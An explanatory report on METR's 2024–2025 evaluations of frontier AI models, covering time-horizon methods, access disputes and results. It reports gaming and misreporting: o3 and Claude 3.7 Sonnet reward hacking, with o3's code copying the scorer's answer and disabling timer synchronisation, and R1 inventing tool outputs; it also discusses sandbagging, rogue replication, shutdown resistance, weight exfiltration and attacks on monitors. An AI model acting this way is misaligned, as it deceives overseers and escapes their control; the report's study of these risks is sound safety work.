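# METR's evaluation reports on frontier AI models, 2024–2025: access, findings and reception

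## What METR tests and how it turns scores into human working time

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models can act on their own in ways that could lead to catastrophe. It began as ARC Evals, a small project that Beth Barnes ran inside the Alignment Research Center. The project worked with OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, and Anthropic, which develops Claude. It later became independent of the center and took its present name.

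METR dates its first published results, on GPT-4 and Claude, to March 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents, each combining a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model plan, run commands and see the results. They gave the agents twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's university login by email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On the phishing task, one agent researched a stranger with the target's name and based its email on that person. Human overseers intercepted the emails. They also overrode the models' refusals, because they were testing what the models could do rather than what they were inclined to do.

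METR is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and by a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does not charge companies for testing their models, but it does use a significant amount of free access to those models. It also depends on developers' goodwill to test any model before release.

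METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve reports on named models that METR published between August 2024 and November 2025. Nine were partnership reports, meaning the developer gave access or information for the test.

| Published | Model | Developer | Developer involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Yes |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | Yes |
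| 30 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | Anthropic | Yes |
| 31 January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) and o1 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| 12 February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | No |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Yes |
| 5 March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No |
| 4 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Yes |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | Yes |
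| 27 June 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen models | DeepSeek, Alibaba | No |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | Yes |

### Two threats, and tests easier than either

METR's reports repeatedly address two threats, AI R&D automation and rogue replication. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max defines AI R&D automation as AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster than they would be with no AI help, or that causes an explosive rise in capability some other way. The worry is that AI research speeds up so much that people lose control of the result. In rogue replication, an AI acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of people and resists shutdown. METR treats both as precursors to an AI takeover. If AI systems can do neither, it thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low, though it allows that there are other routes, such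 as sabotage inside an AI company.

Replication is the older concern. Kinniment and colleagues divided it into making money, buying computing power with it, installing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines, and changing course when a plan fails. They deliberately left out escaping from the developer, because the model wouldn't need to escape if someone stole or leaked the weights.

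METR tests models on tasks that are easier than causing either catastrophe, as its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) makes explicit. Failing these tasks is therefore strong evidence that a model couldn't cause the catastrophe, but passing them doesn't show that it could. For example, an AI that could rent servers and keep them while fraud investigators hunted for it should be able to fix a bug in a script, so a model that can't fix the bug very probably can't do the rest.

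Failure is therefore the informative outcome, but only if the model failed because it lacked the ability. Someone else might get the same model through the same tasks with a better scaffold or some extra training, so Kinniment and colleagues stated that their results put no upper bound on the risk from GPT-4 or Claude. (An upper bound here is a level of ability that the evidence shows a model does not exceed.) A model might also be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, and METR conceded in its early 2025 reports that its tests were not robust against this. Once a model passes most of the easy tasks, the argument from failure no longer works, and the tester has to find harder tasks or argue from something else.

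### One evaluation from start to finish

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score and that require the agent to type commands, look at the results and try again. It keeps most of the tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

The main collection is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 97 of them, ranging from one minute of human work to about thirty hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a person one minute. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes 56. Speeding up a program for testing share-trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight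 hours.

RE-Bench is a smaller, harder set of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes describes one of them, building a certain kind of language model without division or exponentiation. The restriction is meant to prevent the model being tested from reciting a standard tutorial from memory.

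METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks in the same environment as the agents. They may browse the web, but they may use AI tools only on RE-Bench, not on the general tasks. For HCAST, METR pays bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. METR kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts after screening. In the 2025 paper, 21 HCAST tasks had no usable human time, so researchers estimated one for each.

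These times are biased in two opposite ways. Dropping failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who got stuck don't count. But the hired experts are new to every problem, which makes tasks look longer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An hour on METR's scale is best read as an hour of work by a capable freelancer on their first day.

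METR then adjusts the scaffold and prompts so that the model shows the most it can do, a process called elicitation. It does this on a separate development set to avoid fitting the agent to the tasks used to score it. For the DeepSeek models, METR used a scaffold called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three without reference to it, and rates all six twice on a scale from −2 to 2. Triframe then runs the command with the highest average rating. DeepSeek-V3 did significantly better with Triframe than with METR's simpler default scaffold.

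This takes judgement. METR's *Resources*, its guide for evaluators, warns that a tester who misses an easily fixed weakness will underrate the model, while one who excuses a real failure as a glitch will overrate it. RE-Bench had a weaker safeguard against these errors in early 2025, because it had no development set of its own and METR did less elicitation on it.

Once the agent is settled, METR runs it several times on each test task. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes using six. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair and suspicious runs need review. METR uses language models and keyword searches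 to flag these runs, and people then read them. If the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task (reward hacking), the reviewers re-score the run as a failure.

For RE-Bench, METR separately compares AI agents with human experts, based on 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people. In the DeepSeek tests, it gave the agent many half-hour attempts and kept the best, so a four-hour budget meant eight attempts. This is not quite equivalent to four hours of human work, which is usually one continuous effort.

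### The time horizon

METR fits a curve to the successes and failures on these tasks, whose human completion times are known, to produce one figure. It had used an early form of the method in its DeepSeek-V3 report, and Kwa and colleagues set it out in full in March 2025. They added 66 short tasks, each taking a person between one and thirty seconds, so that the scale could cover old models such as GPT-2. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold, which for RE-Bench is the average that human experts reach in about eight hours, so respectable partial progress usually counts as a failure. METR gives less weight to each task in a group of similar tasks, so that no one type dominates.

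The chance that a model succeeds on a task of human length *t* is then

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and it equals one half at zero. So when *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. (Kwa and colleagues write "log" without a base. Base 2 makes β the change in log-odds for each doubling of task length.)

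For a hypothetical model with *h* = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a two-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* equals −1 and the chance of success is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. At four hours it is about 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 0.8. σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 when *x* is about 1.39, so log₂ 60 − log₂ *t* must be 1.39/0.6, or about 2.31, and *t* is 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio.

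People often misread the time horizon as the length of time an AI can work independently (METR, 2026). The minutes measure how hard a task is for people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

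The tasks are also less messy than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task on sixteen kinds of "messiness", such as changing conditions or a need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. A time horizon measured on these tasks therefore probably overstates what a model could do in messier conditions, and rogue replication would involve very messy ones.

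The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's estimate. If the sample of tasks is too easy, it inflates every model's horizon together, but the growth rate stays about the same. Horizons doubled about every 212 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

### Why figures from different versions do not compare

Figures from different versions of the task suite can't safely be compared. Two tasks that both take a person an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so a new mix of tasks changes the measured time horizon even when the model is the same.

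METR (2026) measured how its results changed when it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, dropping 15 and revising 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With older models' horizons lower and newer ones' higher, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but that accounts for a relatively small share of the difference.

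The way METR fits the curve can also affect the result. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a term that keeps the fitted curve from following the data too closely, and the 50% horizons of recent models dropped by up to 20%. It adds that results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as models fail fewer of the tasks. The horizons in the 2024 and 2025 reports are best compared with others from the same task suite and analysis, since a difference of a few tens of per cent between versions may be due entirely to the change in method.

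### Access, information and time

How much a test can show also depends on what the developer lets the tester do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. Too little of any of these can lead testers to miss a dangerous ability or report one the model doesn't have. Missing one is the more serious error when an argument relies on models failing the tests.

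A tester without pre-release access can use only the public product, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do and whose usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable figure. Most outside testers get what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Without the chain of thought, it is harder to tell whether a model refused, made little effort or lacked the ability. Testers who can't train the model further (grey-box access) or inspect and alter its internal workings (white-box access) can also miss abilities that prompting alone doesn't reveal. Developers withhold deeper access mainly because it gives outsiders more chance to leak or reconstruct company secrets.

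Testers need information from the developer because a score doesn't show why a model failed a task. The model may lack the ability, or it may have been given hidden instructions not to try. The developer may also have tools that would have let the model succeed, or internal results that contradict the tester's. An outside tester can't discover any of this by running more tasks, so in 2025 METR asked written questions, though it could not check the answers.

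The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of some 2025 models had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, a tester usually cannot build a scaffold to suit the model, devise new tests or repeat the ones that broke. METR estimates that even a routine run takes at least one to two weeks, so a one-week window leaves almost no time to fix problems. During a longer window, however, the developer may keep training the model, and then the checkpoint under test, a saved version from some point in that training, is no longer the model that the public gets.

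## GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4.5: short tests that could not set an upper bound

### The 2024 dispute over access

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the leading AI companies' safety practices on a blog, argued in a post that METR had no standing arrangements to see their models before release, contrary to what many people in AI safety believed in early 2024. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Stein-Perlman had found only one recent case of a company sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator, when Google DeepMind gave the UK AI Safety Institute minimal access. Stein-Perlman later added a case the post had missed, in which Google gave outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off.

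Part of the disagreement was about what counts as outside testing. Companies often invited experts to red-team their models, which meant each expert spent perhaps ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Stein-Perlman didn't think this could replace standard tests run by a specialist team that had spent something like 10,000 hours building them.

Anthropic had said that working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support from its own staff, but hadn't explained why. Someone who had worked on the collaboration at METR offered an admittedly oversimplified explanation. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models, while METR needed the model to stay online and answer many requests, with access limited to the right people. Both organisations were also growing fast, so the people in charge of the project kept changing. These difficulties arise mostly during setup.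 The same person thought sharing the next model should take one click, as long as the company trusted the evaluator not to leak. They proposed that whenever ten people at a company have access to a model, at least one person at METR should too.

Some of the reasons may have been less practical. According to one second-hand account, an employee of a leading company said that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at eliciting its own models' abilities. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone outside the company check the result.

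In a statement published by the end of May 2024, METR described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations and said nobody should consider it an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, so METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. METR also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen examples) and never had access to the version that OpenAI launched, which accepted longer inputs and was better at solving problems. METR was willing to act as an outside evaluator, but its first priority was to develop methods that governments, companies or other testers could use.

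METR's staff conceded that they were short-staffed and couldn't promise a thorough test at short notice. They still thought testing was limited more by how much the companies were willing to share, especially for less demanding kinds of scrutiny, such as having a METR employee watch a company run its own tests. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes said that METR had no authority to warn people if it found a problem. It could alert government agencies with a legal right to know, but its main response to an alarming score would be to run more tests.

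The reports that began in August 2024 improved on this because METR could publish its findings. METR's *Evaluation reports* still describes them as partly a way to pilot arrangements for outside evaluation.

### GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet: results after release

OpenAI brought in METR after releasing the text version of GPT-4o in May 2024, so the test could not have influenced the decision to release it. METR ran a simple agent on its autonomy tasks and compared the results with those of people given different amounts of time. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's testing and risks, lists 77 tasks in 30 families. The October version of the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists 86 tasks in 31 families and reports METR's conclusion that GPT-4o showed no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4.

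OpenAI's own tests had similar results. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials on tasks related to autonomous replication and all ten trials on a selection of METR's machine-learning tasks. It could often do single steps, such as creating login keys or connecting to a remote machine, but lost a lot of time to simple mistakes. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but people who read them found that they had failed. In one of these, GPT-4o was supposed to set up a web server that delivered a language model's answers, but it set up the server without the language model.

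This result is the easiest to interpret. A model that gets stuck on such errors is far from running independently, and only a large elicitation failure could hide much more ability.

Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* mentions only that METR "did an initial exploration" of abilities relevant to autonomy, and gives no result. The UK AI Safety Institute had tested a near-final version, but Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that even the institute had received very shallow access. Anthropic described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal, which suggests that outside testers lacked them, though Anthropic did not say so. This matters for any capability test because, as Anthropic itself warned, refusals and hedged answers can make a model look less able than it is.

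METR published its report on 30 October, more than four months after the release. By then Anthropic had replaced the model with an upgraded version of the same name.

### o1-preview and spurious failures

METR published its report on o1-preview on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released the model. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering. METR tested it and the smaller o1-mini, and found that neither outperformed the best public model METR had evaluated. But METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

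METR reportedly had about ten days to test o1-preview. METR's initial scaffold suited the model badly, and a few days of work on the scaffold improved the results substantially. Even then, many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With no sign that the gains had run out, the final score mostly reflects how much time the testers had. Outside developers did get more out of o1-preview after its release. A METR researcher pointed to AIDE, a scaffold that substantially improved the model's coding.

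METR calls a failure spurious when something other than a lack of ability seems to have caused it. Barnes's examples include a model refusing a task on ethical grounds, writing its commands in the wrong format, or submitting its work very early without checking it. Testers can see such problems in the transcript and often fix them.

METR's guide for evaluators warns that discounting these failures risks excusing real ones as glitches. An agent that never checks its work, for instance, arguably has a real weakness. In an online discussion of the o1 results, the METR researcher partly agreed, writing that METR's category was broad and included many problems that small changes to the scaffold probably wouldn't fix. In earlier models, about half of the failures that METR classed as spurious could be fixed with little effort.

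Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and reviewers class 42 of its 60 failures as spurious (70%, a share that came up in the discussion). Counting all 42 as successes would give a score of 82%. If only half of them are fixable, the score is at most 61%, because an agent that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next. The objection therefore rules out 82%, but the uncorrected 40% could still be far too low. The figure of half is one researcher's estimate from other models, so it can't be used to correct o1-preview's score. It mainly shows how wide the uncertainty was after ten days.

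More time would have narrowed the range but might not have produced an upper bound, because nobody can try every prompt. Anyone who says a model can't do something is therefore assuming that the testers tried as hard as any user will after release, which is seldom true of a small team with a few days. To make up for this, the METR researcher suggested giving testers an advantage over ordinary users, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, or permission to fine-tune it. OpenAI had done something similar in its own biology tests of GPT-4o, using a research version trained to answer dangerous questions directly, but outside evaluators rarely get such help.

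### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* mentions METR's "independent assessment" without giving its results. METR said in an announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, that it had tested the model before release and would report soon. The report, which also covered o1, came on 31 January 2025, fourteen weeks after the release of the upgraded Sonnet and eight weeks after that of o1. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, not the released model or the more powerful o1-pro.

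The preliminary results Barnes had shown in her talk depended heavily on how METR set up the agent. She presented two charts of scores on METR's AI research tasks, one meant to look as reassuring as possible and the other to look alarming. In the reassuring chart, the original Sonnet works continuously for eight hours but soon stops improving, while the human experts start slowly and reach much higher scores. In the alarming chart, the upgraded Sonnet makes separate half-hour attempts and keeps the best one, and it does much better. Switching to separate attempts helped the upgraded model more than the original. The two scored similarly when working continuously, so a tester who used only that set-up might have concluded that the upgrade hardly mattered for AI research.

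The short tests could not set an upper bound because the agents were erratic. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* found that most of their solutions scored close to zero, but that they submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as human experts and occasionally produced a very good one. Both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human experts' solutions to a problem that involved speeding up code for graphics chips. All the agents in the study did better than people who had two hours but worse than people who had eight.

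Barnes was undecided about whether keeping the best attempt is fair. It works when a task has a clear score and a failed attempt does no harm. An agent trying to survive on its own would seldom meet those conditions, since it can't undo a mistake that alerts the people looking for it. AI research is closer to the test conditions, because staff could build a system in which bad experiments are easy to discard. Developers could also train a model on its own best attempts, which Barnes expected would make a single attempt roughly as good as the best of many is now.

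When asked how METR could know that a low score wasn't due to weak elicitation, Barnes answered, "Basically we can't." METR could fix the obvious faults and leave a safety margin based on how much elicitation had improved earlier models. She was not very worried about models that could do less than a person can in a day, because a model that can't pursue a goal coherently for that long would be handicapped in almost any dangerous plan. Her argument is reassuring about these models, but it depends on a judgement about what a catastrophe would require.

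The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested the same two models before release and ran into similar problems. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but some faults remained when they ran the full tests, so they repeated the process. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. With so few tasks, the standard error on o1's score is about eight percentage points, and the institutes note that this leaves out any effect of a different agent design.

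US AISI and UK AISI also tested the upgraded Sonnet's biology capabilities and safeguards. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet scored well below human experts without software tools and above them with tools. The institutes deliberately tuned their agents more to the two Sonnet versions than to the other models, so any bias would exaggerate Sonnet's lead, which is the safer error when looking for new dangers.

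The institutes covered more kinds of risk than METR and gave the companies their initial findings before each release. But they had limited time with each model, and in both reports they declined to say whether it was safe to release. They expected users to discover techniques the institutes had missed. METR's own methods therefore do not fully explain its trouble with o1-preview.

### GPT-4.5: one week with an earlier checkpoint

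METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, according to the system card that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 February. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret them. METR ran quick experiments on its general autonomy and AI research tasks and found that the model performed between GPT-4o and o1, as it had in OpenAI's benchmark figures, with a 50% time horizon of about 30 minutes.

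This agreement made a serious fault in METR's set-up less likely. METR wanted to take the idea further by having outsiders verify developers' internal results, which would partly make up for short access. However, METR ran GPT-4.5 in a scaffold optimised for o1, so any bias probably went against GPT-4.5, the reverse of the institutes' choice with Sonnet.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a low risk for autonomy while describing its own tests as a lower bound on what the model could do. The better argument for releasing GPT-4.5 was that it did worse than o1 and two other OpenAI systems on most of the company's risk tests, so it was unlikely to add a new danger. METR's finding that o1-preview didn't exceed the best public model supports the same kind of argument. This argument doesn't need an upper bound, but it depends on a fair comparison between the models and doesn't work when a new model is the strongest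 yet.

### Why METR thinks testing before release is not enough

The GPT-4.5 system card says that outsiders who test a fully trained model can give only "limited safety assurances". It suggests testing during development, checking for sandbagging and allowing for known gaps in elicitation. Six weeks earlier, on 17 January 2025, METR had made the broader argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that even a perfect test just before release would come too late for some dangers.

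Testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mostly endanger their buyers. A powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal its weights, whether or not the company ever releases it. Employees may misuse it in secret. The model may also pursue goals that its developers didn't intend, and could sabotage their research or copy its weights to outside computers during internal use or even training. A company can end the risk from public use by withdrawing the model, but thieves can take the weights for as long as they exist.

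METR therefore wanted companies to forecast what their next model could do, avoid building models that their safeguards couldn't handle, and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to secure model weights better, monitor internal use, protect whistleblowers more strongly, and publish how they decide to build larger models and what dangerous abilities they find. METR accepted that openness can conflict with security, and compared responsible disclosure to the handling of software flaws, which researchers don't always announce at once.

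This argument about timing doesn't depend on METR's difficulties with o1-preview or GPT-4.5, and it applies to models much more capable than these. A model with a half-hour horizon would pose little danger inside a company by Barnes's standard of a day's human work. But the METR researcher who discussed o1 thought companies were probably already using models internally before anyone tested them for release. METR thought tests before release were probably still necessary, since they can prevent many of the harms that outside users might cause.

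METR has since done some of the internal work it recommended. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside their companies. The OpenAI exercise also involved an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

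## DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini: tests without the developer, and models that cheat

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run them. METR could therefore test DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, without an agreement with the company, and DeepSeek could not set a deadline or hold back the results.

### DeepSeek-R1: open weights and no help from the developer

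METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from 5 March, covers 76 tasks, including the seven in RE-Bench. METR had already tested DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering, so comparing it with R1 would show how much R1's reasoning added. METR ran R1 on Fireworks, a commercial hosting service, to keep its private tasks out of DeepSeek's training data. The hosting was sometimes unstable, and METR discarded about 3% of runs because they timed out.

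R1 also had no built-in way to call tools. METR told it to write its commands in marked blocks of code, ran only the first block in each reply, and left R1's earlier reasoning out of the conversation history. Less than a week of this kind of work noticeably improved R1's scores on the development tasks, so a longer effort might have raised them further.

R1's 50% time horizon was slightly over 35 minutes, compared with slightly under 33 minutes for V3. In February, METR had estimated V3's at about 30 minutes on a somewhat different set of tasks, so changing the tasks made about as much difference as adding reasoning.

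On six of RE-Bench's seven tasks, R1 matched a human expert at the 28th percentile when given 16 hours per task. METR left out the seventh because an agent could do well on it through a lucky guess. R1's 16-hour score was the best of 32 half-hour attempts, and METR simulated 16 hours of human work by taking the better of two experts' eight-hour results. Even with 16 hours, R1 did only about as well as o1 did with one.

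METR had expected reasoning to help more. On its tasks, the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was much larger than the gap between V3 and R1. R1 had also beaten V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, two benchmarks of programming-contest problems. But it gained only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real issues from open-source projects, and 3 on another coding benchmark. METR's tasks are more like those issues than like contest problems.

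When R1 understood the question, it could sometimes write a medium-length program correctly on the first try. But it sometimes invented outputs for tools it had never run, and it kept trying to repair faulty code when starting again would probably have worked better. METR speculated that some basic training for agent work could help significantly. R1 was slow, but METR didn't think this explained its poor RE-Bench score, because R1 divided its time between thinking and running commands much as other models did.

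METR concluded that the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the state of the art on its tasks and 5 to 28 times cheaper, depending on the host. A month earlier, it had put the lag at six months and said that open-weight models used to be much further behind. The lower price matters for risk because a user can spend the savings on more attempts, and R1's RE-Bench scores rose with its time budget. METR found no strong evidence that R1 could carry out cyberattacks, replicate on its own, or do autonomous tasks better than an expert could in half an hour.

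Open weights remove several of the obstacles METR met with OpenAI and Anthropic. Testers can take as long as they like, read the whole chain of thought, fine-tune the model and publish without permission. They also test the same model that the public gets. METR used little of this freedom with R1. It called its elicitation "moderate" and reported no fine-tuning.

However, the weights don't show how the developer made the model. METR had nobody to ask whether DeepSeek had trained R1 to underperform on tests, and its own tests could not rule this out. If METR had found that R1 was dangerous, it would also have been too late to affect the release, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

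METR could still check some of DeepSeek's claims. The company had published high scores for V3 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. To check whether V3 had memorised the answers, METR tested it on paraphrased versions of the questions and on 18 that the benchmark's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the paraphrases and around 10% better on the unpublished questions, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its score.

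### The June 2025 re-measurement

In June, METR measured both models again, along with an updated version of each and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, and added the very short tasks from the time-horizon paper. METR spent roughly one workday per model on elicitation. The table shows the results alongside METR's figures for other developers' models.

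| Model | Released | 50% horizon in minutes (confidence interval) | 80% horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 (46–169) | 20 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 78 (35–152) | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54 (28–89) | 15 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 (18–82) | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (update) | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 (13–58) | 5 |
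| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (update) | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 (2–11) | 1 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 (1–5) | 0.4 |

The updated R1 falls between the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which came out seven and six months before it, so the lag had hardly changed. R1's lead over V3 had grown, with a horizon less than 10% longer than V3's in March and almost 50% longer in June. The intervals are wide, but the small benefit from reasoning that surprised METR may largely reflect the tasks it happened to use.

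### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: nearly an hour

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon in the March 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues, at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%. This put it above the long-run trend, though by a margin hard to distinguish from noise. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering work on eliciting the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities, but ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in existing scaffolding with minor changes at most. Kwa and colleagues regarded their results as a reasonable lower bound.

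Anthropic cooperated with METR's separate evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which the model also did well on RE-Bench. METR published its report on 4 April, almost six weeks after the model's release and two weeks after the paper reported the model's horizon. The RE-Bench result should be treated with some caution, because METR later reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tried to cheat on its tests in much the same way as OpenAI's o3.

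### o3 and o4-mini: fifteen days with earlier checkpoints

METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card. METR tested earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI again shared some of its internal results and helped METR interpret them. METR published its report on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released the models. It estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and about an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both were longer than any other public model's and longer than METR had projected from the trend. METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

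METR had twice as long to test as it had with GPT-4.5, but TechCrunch still reported that the testing time was short. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI sometimes gave testers less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automating tests had saved time.

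Automation only partly addresses the complaint, since METR's automated tests still needed people to repair tasks and read suspicious runs. A former technical employee of OpenAI separately called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of final models. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. METR's evidence on o3 partly supports this, since METR found similar cheating in the earlier and released versions.

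Readers of METR's report soon noticed that o3 had the longest horizon METR had measured but a worse average on RE-Bench than other models, which seemed contradictory. A METR researcher replied in an online discussion that o3 and o4-mini had solved some tasks of more than an hour on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about zero. These included a few tasks of more than four hours on which no earlier model had done well, so the new models were not limited to shorter tasks. The researcher guessed that their training had resembled HCAST more than RE-Bench. Another reply pointed out that the RE-Bench chart covered only five tasks, while the horizon estimate used almost 200.

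RE-Bench has so few tasks that one or two bad results can sharply lower a model's average while hardly affecting its time horizon. Cheating probably widened the gap, because METR gives no credit for a successful cheat and o3 cheated far more often on RE-Bench.

### What the cheating looked like

In one task, METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. METR's scoring program timed the code and compared its output with a correct answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3's code took the correct answer from the running scoring program and returned it. The code also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

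Older examples of reward hacking often involved systems that couldn't recognize what their designers wanted, but o3 usually could. When METR asked it whether the first plan to cheat shown in the post followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted.

METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model can read the whole scoring program there, which makes cheating easier and may also give it the idea. RE-Bench's tasks are also harder, and METR used different scaffolding for them.

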